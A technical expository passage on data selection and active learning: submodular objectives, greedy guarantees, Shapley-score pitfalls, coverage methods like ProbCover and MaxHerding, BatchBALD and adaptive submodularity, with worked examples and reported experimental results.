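A *naive Bayes classifier* uses counts to estimate how common each label is and how often each feature value, such as a word, occurs with each label. To classify an input, it multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent once the label is known.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If every example has d features, the log-likelihood of the pool is

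Σ n(x, y) log k(x, y) − (d − 1) Σ n_y log k_y − n log k,

where n(x, y) is the number of pool examples with feature value x and label y, and k(x, y) is the number of such examples in the selection. Fixing the size and class proportions again makes the last two terms constant. The first term has diminishing returns because each further count raises a logarithm by less. Functions of this kind, which add up concave functions of counts, are called feature-based functions.

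The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the classifier adds a small number α to every count. Wei used α = 0.02 in experiments on text. Suppose the word "refund" occurs 60 times in the pool's complaints. The first occurrence among the selected complaints adds 60 × log(1.02/0.02), or about 236, to the objective. The second adds 41 and the third adds 24. So the objective mostly rewards including each common word at least once with each label, much like a coverage function.

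The guarantee covers only the improvement over a model whose counts are all α. With a small α, that model fits the pool very badly, so a selection that achieves 63% of the best possible improvement may still fit much worse than the best selection.

Wei also shows that the selection with the highest likelihood produces the model closest to the one trained on the whole pool, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A high likelihood therefore means that the developer has reproduced the full-pool model with less data. If the pool contains systematic labelling errors, a high-likelihood selection will reproduce those errors too.

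When documents differ in length, the formula has another term, which depends on the number of words selected from each class. Wei, Iyer and Bilmes remove this term by scaling word counts so that every document has the same length.

### Class quotas and the guarantee

The theorem requires that the number of items be the only limit on a selection, so it doesn't apply when class proportions are fixed. Under limits of this kind, greedy selection in general guarantees only half the maximum, or 1/(1 + c) of it for an objective with curvature c. A more complicated algorithm restores the 1 − 1/e guarantee, but Wei reports that a straightforward implementation takes at least n⁷ steps.

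Neither classifier requires this algorithm. Both objectives are sums of separate functions, one for each class, and selecting an example of one class doesn't change the gains in any other. The quotas therefore split the task into independent problems, each with its own budget. Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the maximum in each class, and therefore at least 63% of the total maximum.

### Experiments on text and digits

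Wei, Iyer and Bilmes tested both objectives on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,774 posts from 20 online discussion groups. They selected between 100 and 1,000 labelled posts, trained a classifier to identify each post's group, and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. For each classifier, the matching objective gave lower test error than random selection at every size. Both objectives also helped logistic regression, although neither derivation applies to it.

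The random baseline had no class quotas, so the quotas may explain part of the gain. They probably don't explain much of it, because even a random sample of 100 posts has only about a 0.6% chance of missing any given discussion group.

At larger budgets, however, an active-learning method trained better naive Bayes classifiers than the method that knew every label in the pool. The active-learning method had to guess the labels of the posts it was choosing between. This suggests that choosing posts to fit the pool well was no longer the same as choosing them to classify new posts accurately.

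The link was weaker still for a neural network. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour objective worked well for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For a small convolutional network, it helped at small budgets but did only about as well as random selection at larger ones. Wei concludes that the objective doesn't match the properties of the network.

### A pool of duplicates

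In some pools, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on new inputs is exactly a coverage function. Suppose the shop uses one to sort incoming messages into 11 topics. The pool has ten nearly identical messages on each topic, and every new message is closer to the pool's messages on its own topic than to any others. As soon as the shop selects one message on a topic, the classifier gets all new messages on that topic right. Before that, it gets them all wrong, because no selected example has the correct label.

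Accuracy is therefore the total share of new messages whose topic the selection covers. Suppose the first topic accounts for 10% of new messages and each of the others for 9%. With a budget of ten, the best selection covers the first topic and nine others, for an accuracy of 91%.

Greedy selection finds it because, after the first pick, the other nine messages on the same topic have a marginal gain of zero, so the next pick comes from a new topic.

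Many developers use top-k selection instead. Two scores are especially common:

- The *leave-one-out score* is the drop in model value when the developer removes one example from the full pool and retrains.
- The *Shapley score* is an example's average marginal gain when the developer adds all the examples in random order. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players.

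Computing leave-one-out scores for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. The number of runs needed for exact Shapley scores generally grows exponentially with n, so developers estimate them from randomly sampled orderings of the examples. But even exact scores lead to bad selections here.

A message adds to accuracy only if it comes before the other nine on its topic, which happens in a tenth of all random orders. Each message on the first topic therefore has a Shapley score of 10%/10 = 1%, and every other message scores 0.9%. The ten highest-scoring messages are all on the first topic.

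Leave-one-out scores are zero for every message, because nine near-copies remain after any removal. The top ten are then simply ten random messages.

| Selection method | What it selects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | one message on each of ten topics | 91% |
| Top ten by leave-one-out score | ten random messages | 63% on average |
| Top ten by Shapley score | ten messages on the first topic | 10% |

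Leave-one-out can do much worse. Suppose the pool also contains 10,000 copies of an old advertisement that customers almost never send. All the scores are still zero, but a random selection now consists almost entirely of advertisements, and average accuracy falls to about 1%. The advertisements don't affect greedy selection.

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) proves that for any budget k of at least two, there are nearest-neighbour problems with a monotone submodular objective in which top-k selection by either score reaches only about 1/k of the maximum. Sampling examples in proportion to their Shapley scores can fail just as badly, even if the developer recomputes the scores after every pick. This happens when a pool has a few valuable groups and so many groups of little value that their combined scores lead to most of the picks coming from them.

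The Shapley score is a reasonable way to divide value fairly among contributors. If ten people each contributed a copy of the same message, it would be reasonable to pay each a tenth of the message's value. But the shop can't use that fair price to decide whether to buy a second copy.

### Low curvature makes fixed scores safer

If the curvature c is below 1, every example keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of its standalone value, whatever else the developer selects, so a fixed score can't be too far from the example's current marginal gain.

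The remaining example with the highest leave-one-out score always adds at least 1 − c times the largest available gain. Each pick is therefore approximately greedy, which guarantees at least 1 − e^(−(1−c)) of the maximum. Shapley scores can be too high as well as too low, which weakens the guarantee to 1 − e^(−(1−c)²). *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* proves both bounds.

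A more direct argument improves these bounds. By submodularity, the value of any selection is at least the sum of its leave-one-out scores. For the top-k selection, this sum is at least as large as for the best selection, O. Each example in O has a leave-one-out score of at least 1 − c times its standalone value, and the standalone values in O sum to at least the maximum. Top-k selection by leave-one-out therefore reaches at least 1 − c times the maximum. The same steps give a factor of (1 − c)² for Shapley scores.

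| Curvature | Greedy selection | Top-k by leave-one-out | Top-k by Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst-case guarantees. Any pool with exact duplicates has a curvature of 1, which puts it in the bottom row. The paper therefore recommends removing near-duplicates before scoring, or scoring whole clusters or sources of data instead of single examples.

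### How many groups a fixed score covers

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study the same problem for a broader class of models, those that predict from a list of numerical features, such as the output of a previously trained image model. A linear model trained on a selection can use only the feature directions that the selected examples contain. Their coverage objective measures how much of the feature variation lies outside those directions.

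In general this objective is only a surrogate for prediction error. The two are equal if the examples fall into groups whose members have identical features and the same correct answer, and nearly equal if the features within a group differ slightly. The excess error is then the sum of fixed amounts, one for each group with no selected example. In classification, the model does no better than chance on such a group.

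Real data fits this description only partly. In Bai and Zhi's image data, group membership accounted for between 46% and 74% of the variation in what the model had to predict. Still, their classifiers got only 0–5% of test images right in classes with no selected example.

Suppose there are r groups of equal size and importance. A score that treats the groups alike, as exact Shapley and leave-one-out scores do here, gives every example the same value. Top-k selection is then random. In a large pool, it misses a given group with probability (1 − 1/r)^k, so on average it covers

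r(1 − (1 − 1/r)^k)

groups. Greedy selection covers a new group with every pick until none are left, so it covers k or r groups, whichever is smaller. For ten groups, the numbers are:

| Budget | Groups covered by equal scores, on average | Groups covered by greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 10 |

The difference is largest when the budget is about the same as the number of groups. At r = k, random selection covers a share 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the groups, the same share that the 1978 theorem guarantees for greedy selection. The theorem alone therefore does not show that greedy selection does better than random selection on such a pool, even though it covers every group.

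Selecting by scores that vary can do worse than selecting at random, because many of the top-ranked examples may come from the same few groups. Bai and Zhi prove that with equal groups, selecting by a group value plus independent noise can't cover more groups on average than random selection.

This result can reverse if the groups differ in size. Suppose nine groups have one example each and a tenth has 91. With a budget of nine, selecting the examples with the highest scores takes all nine single examples if the score is higher for rarer groups. Shapley scores have this property if the groups have equal value, because each group's value is divided among its members.

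### Coverage in the experiments

Bai and Zhi first tested the theory on artificial data with ten classes. With a budget of ten, greedy facility location covered 9.7 classes on average and reached 89.5% accuracy. Top-k selection by Shapley score covered 6.0 classes and reached 61.5%, about the same as random selection (60.1%). The best fixed score reached 63.7%. With a budget of 30, the best fixed score matched greedy selection. The advantage also disappeared when Bai and Zhi added enough noise to the features to break up the groups.

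They then used real images, with features from a pretrained image model that they left unchanged. They selected as many images as there were classes, without looking at the labels, and then trained a simple linear classifier on the labelled selection. Test accuracy was:

| Selection method | CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | Food-101 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4% | 17.5% | 49.0% |
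| Top-k by leverage | 17.5% | 12.9% | 37.5% |
| Top-k by typicality | 22.4% | 6.3% | 22.4% |
| Greedy facility location | 40.5% | 25.4% | 68.6% |

Leverage favours images with unusual features, and typicality favours those that resemble many others. Selecting by either score did worse than random selection on all three collections and covered fewer classes.

To separate the effect of the score from the effect of using it only once, Bai and Zhi tried a measure of how much an example should reduce uncertainty about other inputs. On CIFAR-100, greedy selection, which recomputed this measure after each pick, led to 41.1% accuracy. Ranking the images once by this measure and keeping the top k led to 21.6%, which was worse than the 28.0% from random selection.

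The results don't depend on the linear classifier. With a small neural network trained on the same features, greedy selection beat random selection by 13.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.1 for the linear classifier. The methods also ranked in the same order when Bai and Zhi trained a network from scratch and when they fine-tuned the image model. Across six experimental settings, selections that covered more classes tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.94.

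### Why balancing the classes often suffices

If the developer already has labels, a simpler remedy is to take the same number of examples from each class, choosing the highest-scoring ones within it. With one image per class, taking the most typical image beat greedy facility location by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 17 on Flowers-102. The two methods tied on a collection of pet photos.

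This works because the pretrained image model puts the images of each class in roughly one cluster, so the classes are the groups the classifier needs to cover. Quotas cover every class by design. Greedy facility location doesn't use the labels, and on CIFAR-100 it covered only about 78 of the 100 classes.

The choice within each class matters too. On CIFAR-10, Bai and Zhi also computed exact Shapley scores for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Selecting the k images with the highest scores gave 43% accuracy, compared with 54% for random selection. Adding class quotas ensured that all ten classes were covered and raised accuracy to 68%. Greedy facility location covered only nine classes on average but reached 78%, presumably because it chose more representative images.

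Quotas are less useful if the labels are too coarse. CIFAR-100's 100 classes also belong to 20 broader categories. When Bai and Zhi selected 100 images using only the broad categories but tested the classifier on all 100 classes, the results were:

| Selection method | Accuracy on the 100 classes |
|---|---|
| Equal quotas, most typical images | 24.0% |
| Equal quotas, random images | 26.6% |
| Greedy facility location, no labels | 39.2% |
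| Equal quotas, facility location within each category | 41.9% |
| Equal quotas for the 100 true classes | 47.4% |

The best practical method here was facility location within class quotas, which is the objective that Wei, Iyer and Bilmes derived for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Bai and Zhi suggest choosing between the two remedies in advance by grouping the features into as many clusters as there are labels and measuring how well the clusters match the labels. If the match is above a fixed threshold, the developer should balance the classes, and otherwise use coverage. This rule selected the right remedy on all five collections with their normal labels. It selected the wrong one for the broad CIFAR-100 categories, where the match was 0.466, just above the threshold of 0.45. Bai and Zhi recommend trying both methods when the result is this close.

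### Waterbirds and corrupted images

Coverage can't help with groups that the features don't distinguish. Waterbirds contains photos of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds, which makes four groups. The two groups with birds on unexpected backgrounds are rare. A classifier that relies on the background will be right most of the time but wrong about these birds.

The image model's features mainly reflected the background, so facility location chose images from the two common groups. Even with 100 images, it covered only about two of the four groups. With a budget of 20, Bai and Zhi found that accuracy on the classifier's worst group was 21–23% for the coverage methods, 36% for random selection, 43% for balancing the two kinds of bird, and 67% for balancing all four groups. Balancing all four requires knowing which group each photo belongs to.

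Facility location is monotone and submodular on Waterbirds too, but two photos with similar features can still differ in the way that matters for the task. Bai and Zhi therefore advise developers to check directly how well a selection represents minorities, rather than rely on a diversity objective to protect them.

Selecting for coverage can also favor bad data. Bai and Zhi replaced 30% of the CIFAR-100 pool with corrupted examples that had unusual features and random labels. Of the examples that greedy facility location selected, 97% were corrupted, and the resulting classifier was 1% accurate, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 16% with random selection and 23% with top-k selection by typicality. Applying coverage to only the more typical half of the pool avoided all the corrupted examples and raised accuracy to 39%.

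### Data Shapley against random selection

Fixed scores work better for finding bad examples than for choosing among good ones. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, tested *Data Shapley*, which computes Shapley scores with validation accuracy as the objective. On datasets without added errors, top-k selection by these scores was sometimes no better than random selection and sometimes worse. It improved when some training examples had deliberately wrong labels.

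A mislabelled example usually does harm whatever else is in the training set, so a single number describes it well. The value of a correct example depends much more on the rest of the selection, and Shapley scores lose information about these interactions. An objective on four messages can have 15 different values, one for each non-empty selection, but it has only four Shapley scores. Objectives with different best selections can therefore have identical scores.

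Tian and colleagues keep more of this information by computing a separate Shapley score for each training example's effect on each validation example. They assume that a training example never helps a validation example in one context and harms it in another. Under this assumption, the sum of the selected examples' scores for a validation example is a good indicator of whether the model will get it right, and the model usually does once the sum passes some threshold.

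Estimating thousands of thresholds would take a lot of computation, so the method replaces them with a smooth curve, −e^(−λx), where x is the sum of the scores for one validation example and λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. It sums the curves over all validation examples and selects data greedily to maximise the total. If no Shapley score is negative, this objective is monotone and submodular, and the 63% guarantee applies.

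The method solves the shop's duplicate problem. For a validation message on the first topic, each of the ten copies has a score of 0.1, and messages on other topics have a score of zero. With λ = 5, the second copy adds only e^(−0.5), or 61%, as much as the first, so it adds 10 × 0.61 = 6.1 units. The first message on any other topic adds 9, so greedy selection moves on to the other topics and reaches the best possible accuracy of 91%. Adding up the scores without the curve would give ordinary top-k selection and an accuracy of 10%.

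Harmful examples have negative scores, which can make the objective non-submodular. But greedy selection rarely picks such examples. On one dataset, the best-scoring 80% of the pool had a submodularity ratio of about 0.85, where 1 would mean the objective is submodular.

In the main experiments, the method beat Data Shapley and random selection at every budget tested, on datasets with and without added label errors. The largest model was Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

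The separate scores require no extra training runs, because measuring validation accuracy already means checking each validation example. Greedily selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples, using 5,000 validation examples, took about 53 seconds. Estimating the Shapley scores still takes the most computation, and for the language models Tian and colleagues used an approximation that avoids retraining.

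## Active learning: choosing which examples to label

A developer whose data is unlabeled can't balance the classes or compute Shapley scores, because both require labels. In active learning, the developer can send a whole batch of examples to the annotators before seeing any labels, or request one label at a time and use each to guide the next choice. With neural networks, developers usually label in batches, because retraining after every label takes too long and a single label hardly changes the model.

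### The k-centre rule

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed choosing a batch that leaves no example in the pool far from a labelled one. Their *k-centre rule* minimises the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest selected example:

r(S) = max over x in the pool of (min over s in S of the distance from x to s).

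The greedy version repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything selected so far. Its radius is at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose the radius is r after k picks, so some example z is r away from its nearest pick. The k picks and z are all at least r apart from one another, because each new pick was the farthest example available at the time, and that distance never increases as the selection grows. In any selection of k examples, at least two of these k + 1 examples have the same nearest selected example. By the triangle inequality, that selected example is at least r/2 from one of them, so no selection of k examples has a radius below r/2.

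The 1 − 1/e theorem doesn't apply here because reductions in the radius don't have diminishing returns. Suppose the pool has examples at −10, 0 and 10 on a line, and the developer has selected the one at 0. Adding the example at 10 leaves the radius at 10, because the example at −10 is still 10 away from the nearest selected one. But if the developer adds the example at −10 first, adding the one at 10 then cuts the radius from 10 to 0, so the same example helps more when it is added later.

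Sener and Savarese connect the radius to accuracy by assuming that the network fits its labelled examples perfectly, and that both its loss and the probability of each label change only gradually with distance. Then, with high probability, the average loss over the pool is at most a constant times the radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label improves this bound only if it reduces the radius.

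The constant can be very large. For a 16-layer network in which the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 2, their formula allows the loss to change by about 20,000 per unit of distance with ten classes, though the loss itself can't exceed 1.42. They point out that a developer can shrink the weights without changing the predicted labels, but this also makes the predictions less confident, which conflicts with the assumption of a perfect fit. The bound gives a reason to try the rule but doesn't predict how accurate it will be.

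In the paper's own experiments, with thousands of labels on three image collections, the rule beat random selection and all the uncertainty-based rules tested. An exact solver was slightly more accurate than greedy selection, but it took about four minutes on 50,000 images, while greedy selection took two seconds.

### ProbCover: a fixed radius

The k-centre rule can work poorly when the budget is too small to cover every group of examples. Suppose a shop's pool has 50 refund requests at position 0 on a line, 49 delivery questions at position 4, and one garbled message at position 20. With a budget of two, selecting a refund request and a delivery question leaves the garbled message 16 away from the nearest selected example. Selecting the garbled message and a refund request gives a radius of only 4. The k-centre rule therefore always selects the garbled message, and a nearest-neighbour classifier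 then gets at most 51 of the 100 messages right.

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduced *ProbCover*, a rule that fixes a radius δ and maximises the share of the pool within δ of a selected example, rather than minimising the radius needed to cover the whole pool. With δ = 1, it selects a refund request and a delivery question, which cover 99 of the 100 messages. The objective is a coverage function in which each example covers its neighbours, so greedy selection has the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

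Covered examples get correct predictions only if nearby examples share labels. Call an example *pure* if everything within δ of it has the same label, and let purity be the share of examples that are pure. For a nearest-neighbour classifier,

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

The first term accounts for errors on uncovered examples. If the classifier gets a covered example wrong, the nearest selected example is within δ of it and has a different label, so the covered example is not pure and the second term accounts for the error.

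If the best selection covers 80% of the pool and purity is 95%, its error is at most 25%. The greedy theorem guarantees only 63% of that coverage, or about 51% of the pool, which allows an error of up to 54%. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity.

The developer can't measure purity without labels, so Yehuda and colleagues estimate it. They group the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treat the clusters as labels, and take the largest radius at which 95% of examples are pure. They measure distances between features that a self-supervised model learned from unlabelled images. Using distances between raw pixels instead made the results significantly worse.

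On CIFAR-10, the better rule depended on the number of labels. ProbCover did better than k-centre with 100 labels. When Yehuda and colleagues started from 1,000 random labels and added 1,000 more, only ProbCover significantly beat random selection. When they started from 5,000 and added 5,000, k-centre beat random selection and ProbCover was the least effective. Optimising coverage more thoroughly, by choosing the best two examples at each step, didn't improve accuracy.

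### MaxHerding: smooth coverage

ProbCover treats an example at distance 0.99δ as covered and one at 1.01δ as uncovered. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) found that ProbCover's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on δ. The paper's own rule, *MaxHerding*, uses a similarity that decreases gradually with distance, e^(−distance²/2σ²). It greedily selects examples to maximise the average, over the pool, of each example's similarity to its most similar selected example. This objective is facility location divided by the size of the pool, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee applies. Changing the width σ barely affected MaxHerding's accuracy.

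The error bound also has a smooth version:

error ≤ (1 − average similarity to the nearest selected example) + (average similarity to the nearest example with a different label).

Bae and colleagues use feature vectors of length 1 and set σ = 1. Two vectors at right angles then have a similarity of 0.37, so the second term will usually be at least that large. When it is, the bound can't guarantee an accuracy above about 63%, even with complete coverage. (The match with 1 − 1/e is a coincidence.) The evidence for MaxHerding therefore has to come from experiments.

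MaxHerding consistently beat k-centre and uncertainty-based rules on image classification with few labels, though ProbCover did best on the TinyImageNet dataset. In an object detection test with 200 labelled images, MaxHerding scored 5.6 out of 100, while random selection and k-centre both scored 4.4. With 1,000 images, MaxHerding scored 34.9, random selection 33.4 and k-centre 33.2.

Bae and colleagues also tried a slower algorithm for the same objective, which improves a selection by swapping examples in and out. It took more than ten times as long, and after the first few rounds its coverage and accuracy did not differ significantly from those of greedy selection. Greedy selection therefore seems to come close enough to the maximum here. Whether coverage is the right objective matters more, since simple uncertainty rules beat it on CIFAR-10 with thousands of labels.

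### Adding the model's uncertainty

Once a model has learned the typical examples of each class, labels near the boundaries between classes tend to be more useful. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, therefore weight each pool example x by the current model's uncertainty about it, U(x). Their objective is the average over the pool of

U(x) × (similarity of x to its most similar selected example).

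The uncertainty could be high, for example, when the model's two most likely labels have almost equal probabilities. The weights are never negative, so for a fixed model the objective is still monotone and submodular.

The method makes two adjustments that shift the balance as labels accumulate. First, it rescales the model's confidence to match the model's accuracy on held-out labelled examples. An early model is usually bad, so this makes the weights nearly equal and gives roughly MaxHerding. Second, it sets the width σ to the smallest distance between two labelled examples. This distance shrinks as more examples are labelled, and eventually each example covers only itself. The objective is then the total uncertainty of the selected examples, which is modular, so greedy selection becomes top-k selection by uncertainty.

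An older method combines the two ideas by keeping only the M most uncertain examples and running facility location on those. Wei, Iyer and Bilmes tested an active-learning method of this kind on 20 Newsgroups. The selection depends only on uncertainty when M equals the budget, and only on facility location when M is the size of the pool. Bae and colleagues show that a similar method, which clusters the filtered examples, becomes a special case of Uncertainty Herding if greedy coverage replaces the clustering and U is zero for every example below the cut-off.

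After filtering, the guarantee for greedy selection holds only relative to other selections from the filtered pool. If the 100 most uncertain messages are all garbled, a selection can cover them very well and the model may still learn nothing useful from it.

Bae and colleagues report average accuracy relative to random selection, in percentage points:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, few labels | CIFAR-10, many | CIFAR-100, few | CIFAR-100, many | ImageNet, few | ImageNet, many |
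|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin between top two labels | −0.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| k-centre | −2.7 | −10 | −4.5 | −9.6 | −6.6 | −12 |
| Uncertainty filter, then clustering | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

They left out ProbCover because MaxHerding had reliably beaten it. They also set the boundary between few and many labels by hand, and describe small budgets as those where coverage rules win and large ones as those where uncertainty rules win. The reversal between the columns is therefore partly a result of how they chose the budgets. That choice doesn't explain the result for Uncertainty Herding, which did best in all six columns. But with many labels, it beat random selection by only 2 or 3 points.

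Their theorem also gives a guarantee for examples outside the pool, minus an allowance for sampling error. With 100 picks from 50,000 images, 128 features and σ = 1, that allowance is larger than the objective's highest possible value, so for pools of this size only the guarantee for the pool itself is informative.

### Why BALD picks duplicates

Another approach is to choose labels that reveal the most about the model's parameters. A Bayesian model keeps many possible settings of its parameters, each with a probability, instead of a single one. *BALD* (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) scores an example by the mutual information between its unknown label y and the parameters ω:

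I(y; ω) = H(y) − average over ω of H(y | ω).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is high when each version of the model is confident but the versions disagree. If every version is unsure, the two terms cancel, so an example that is simply ambiguous gets a low score.

Suppose the shop's model has four equally likely versions, which make these predictions with certainty:

| Message | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | BALD score |
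|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refund | refund | other | other | 1 bit |
| A′ (a copy of A) | refund | refund | other | other | 1 bit |
| B | refund | other | other | other | 0.81 bits |

For a batch of two, developers usually pick the two examples with the highest scores, here A and A′. The scores sum to 2 bits, but the second label only repeats the first, so the batch yields 1 bit. Adding up separate scores makes the objective modular, so it ignores the overlap.

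*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) scores a whole batch by the mutual information between its joint labels and the parameters. Labeling A and B would leave only version 1 with probability 1/4, only version 2 with probability 1/4, or versions 3 and 4 with probability 1/2. The pair therefore scores 1.5 bits, so B adds 0.5 bits to the 1 bit from A, while A′ would add nothing.

For a fixed model, this objective is monotone and submodular. Once the parameters are known, the labels are independent, so the gain from adding x to a batch S is

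H(label of x | labels of S) − H(label of x | ω).

The second term is the same for every batch, and the first can't increase as S grows, because knowing more labels never increases uncertainty on average. The gain therefore can't increase either. It's never negative, because knowing the parameters leaves no more uncertainty about x's label than knowing the other labels does. Since an empty batch also has value zero, the 1 − 1/e guarantee applies to greedy selection.

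Exact gains take a lot of computation because ten images with ten classes have ten billion combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues used every combination for roughly the first four picks of a batch and sampled 10,000 combinations after that, so the gains for later picks had some estimation error.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with examples chosen in batches of ten, the median number of labels needed for 95% accuracy was 200 with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD. When the pool contained three slightly different copies of each image, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On a harder collection with letters as well as digits, only BatchBALD beat random selection.

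### What the guarantee loses when the model is retrained

BatchBALD's guarantee covers one batch, chosen with one distribution over the model's parameters. When the developer retrains the model on the new labels, that distribution changes, and so does the objective for the next batch. Each batch can still reach 63% of the best value under the model used to choose it, but this doesn't guarantee that all the batches together reach 63% of what the best sequence of batches would have achieved.

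Kirsch and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, the guarantee extends to the whole process. Their argument assumes that an example's BALD score never rises after other examples are labelled. This is true on average over the possible labels, but can fail for the one the developer actually receives. In the table above, B starts with 0.81 bits. If A's label is "refund", only versions 1 and 2 remain, and they disagree about B, so its score rises to 1 bit. If A's label is "other", B's score falls to zero. The average of these two scores is the 0.5 bits that BatchBALD predicted.

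Neural networks add further problems. Kirsch and colleagues approximate the distribution over parameters by randomly switching off parts of the network, and they retrain it from scratch after each batch, so scores can change for reasons unrelated to the new labels. Uncertainty Herding is also affected because its weights and similarity width change between rounds.

ProbCover and MaxHerding avoid this problem if the features and the radius or width stay fixed. Their objectives don't depend on the answers, so successive batches continue a single greedy run, and the guarantee covers all the labels together. If the developer recomputes the features with the retrained model, the distances change and this advantage disappears.

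### Choosing one label at a time

When each answer can guide the next choice, the developer is choosing a *policy*, a plan that specifies the next example for every possible set of answers so far. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended diminishing returns to policies. Let Δ(x | ψ) be the expected gain from labelling x after seeing the answers ψ. An objective is *adaptive monotone* if this gain is never negative. It is *adaptive submodular* if

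Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. The inequality has to hold for every set of answers that could occur, and not just on average. Whether it holds also depends on the probabilities the developer assigns to the answers in advance.

Under both conditions, a policy that always picks the example with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of labels, k. To see why, suppose the greedy policy has seen the answers ψ and the developer then also runs the best policy from the beginning. By adaptive monotonicity, the two policies together are worth at least as much, on average, as the best policy alone. By adaptive submodularity, each of the best policy's k picks adds no more in expectation than the largest gain available at ψ. So the next greedy pick closes, on average, at least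 1/k of the gap between the greedy policy's value and the best policy's, and the rest of the proof is the same as for sets.

For example, suppose the shop refunds parcels that are at least t days late, and the developer doesn't know t, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The pool has seven messages, one for each delay from 1 to 7 days, and each label shows whether staff gave a refund. The objective is the total prior probability of the values of t that the labels have ruled out.

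Suppose the remaining values that predict a refund for some message have total prior probability a, and those that predict no refund have b. The answer is "refund" with probability a/(a + b), which rules out b, and "no refund" with probability b/(a + b), which rules out a. The expected gain is therefore

2ab/(a + b).

This is never negative, and it never rises when a or b falls. Answers can only remove values of t, so a and b can only fall, and the objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. The gains for some of the messages are:

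| Parcel | At the start | After "refund" for 4 days | After "no refund" for 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days late | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days late | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 days late | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 day late | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |

The greedy policy first picks the message about a parcel 4 days late, then the one for 2 or 6 days, and always finds t with three labels. A batch chosen in advance would need all seven labels, because only the message for d days distinguishes t = d from t = d + 1.

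A developer who needs the right answer will care more about how many labels it takes to find it than about the value reached with a fixed budget. When labels are free of errors, the greedy policy needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many labels as the best policy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*). For eight equally likely values, this factor is about 3.1, though the greedy policy is optimal here.

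### Information gain and the EC2 criterion

Information gain is not adaptive submodular, since message B's score rose from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. But when labels are yes-or-no and contain no errors, information gain and the ruled-out probability are both largest for the example that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, so the two greedy policies choose the same examples.

Errors in the labels change this, because one wrong label can rule out the true hypothesis. Golovin and colleagues handle errors by replacing each hypothesis with a group of *noisy copies*, one for each possible pattern of errors. If exactly one label in the pool is wrong, each hypothesis gets one copy for each label that could be the wrong one. The developer then only needs to find the right group, not the right copy within it.

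A policy that tries to rule out as many copies as possible can now waste labels. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, with the first 99 in one group and hypothesis 100 in another, and the answer to question i is "yes" only if hypothesis i is true. Question 100 alone identifies the correct group. But every question rules out the same expected probability, so the greedy policy may start with question 1 and need about 50 questions on average.

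Choosing labels by how much information they give about the group doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two yes-or-no labels are each equally likely to come out either way, and the group depends only on whether they agree. Either label alone gives no information about the group, but once one is known, the other gives a full bit. A greedy policy will therefore pick any other question that gives even a little information before it asks for either of these labels. Golovin and colleagues prove that in some problems this policy needs on the order of n/log n times as many labels as the best one, where n is the number of hypotheses.

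Their fix is the *EC2* criterion (equivalence class edge cutting). An edge joins each pair of hypotheses in different groups, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the objective is the total weight of the edges cut. When every edge is cut, only one group can remain.

In the example with two labels, there are four equally likely combinations of answers and four edges, each with weight 1/16. Asking for either label first leaves two combinations and one uncut edge, for a gain of 3/16. Asking for the other label then gains the remaining 1/16. The gain in edge weight falls from the first label to the second, whereas the gain in information about the group rose from 0 to 1 bit. With the 100 hypotheses, question 100 cuts all 99 edges, while any other question cuts about two on average, so EC2 correctly starts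 with question 100.

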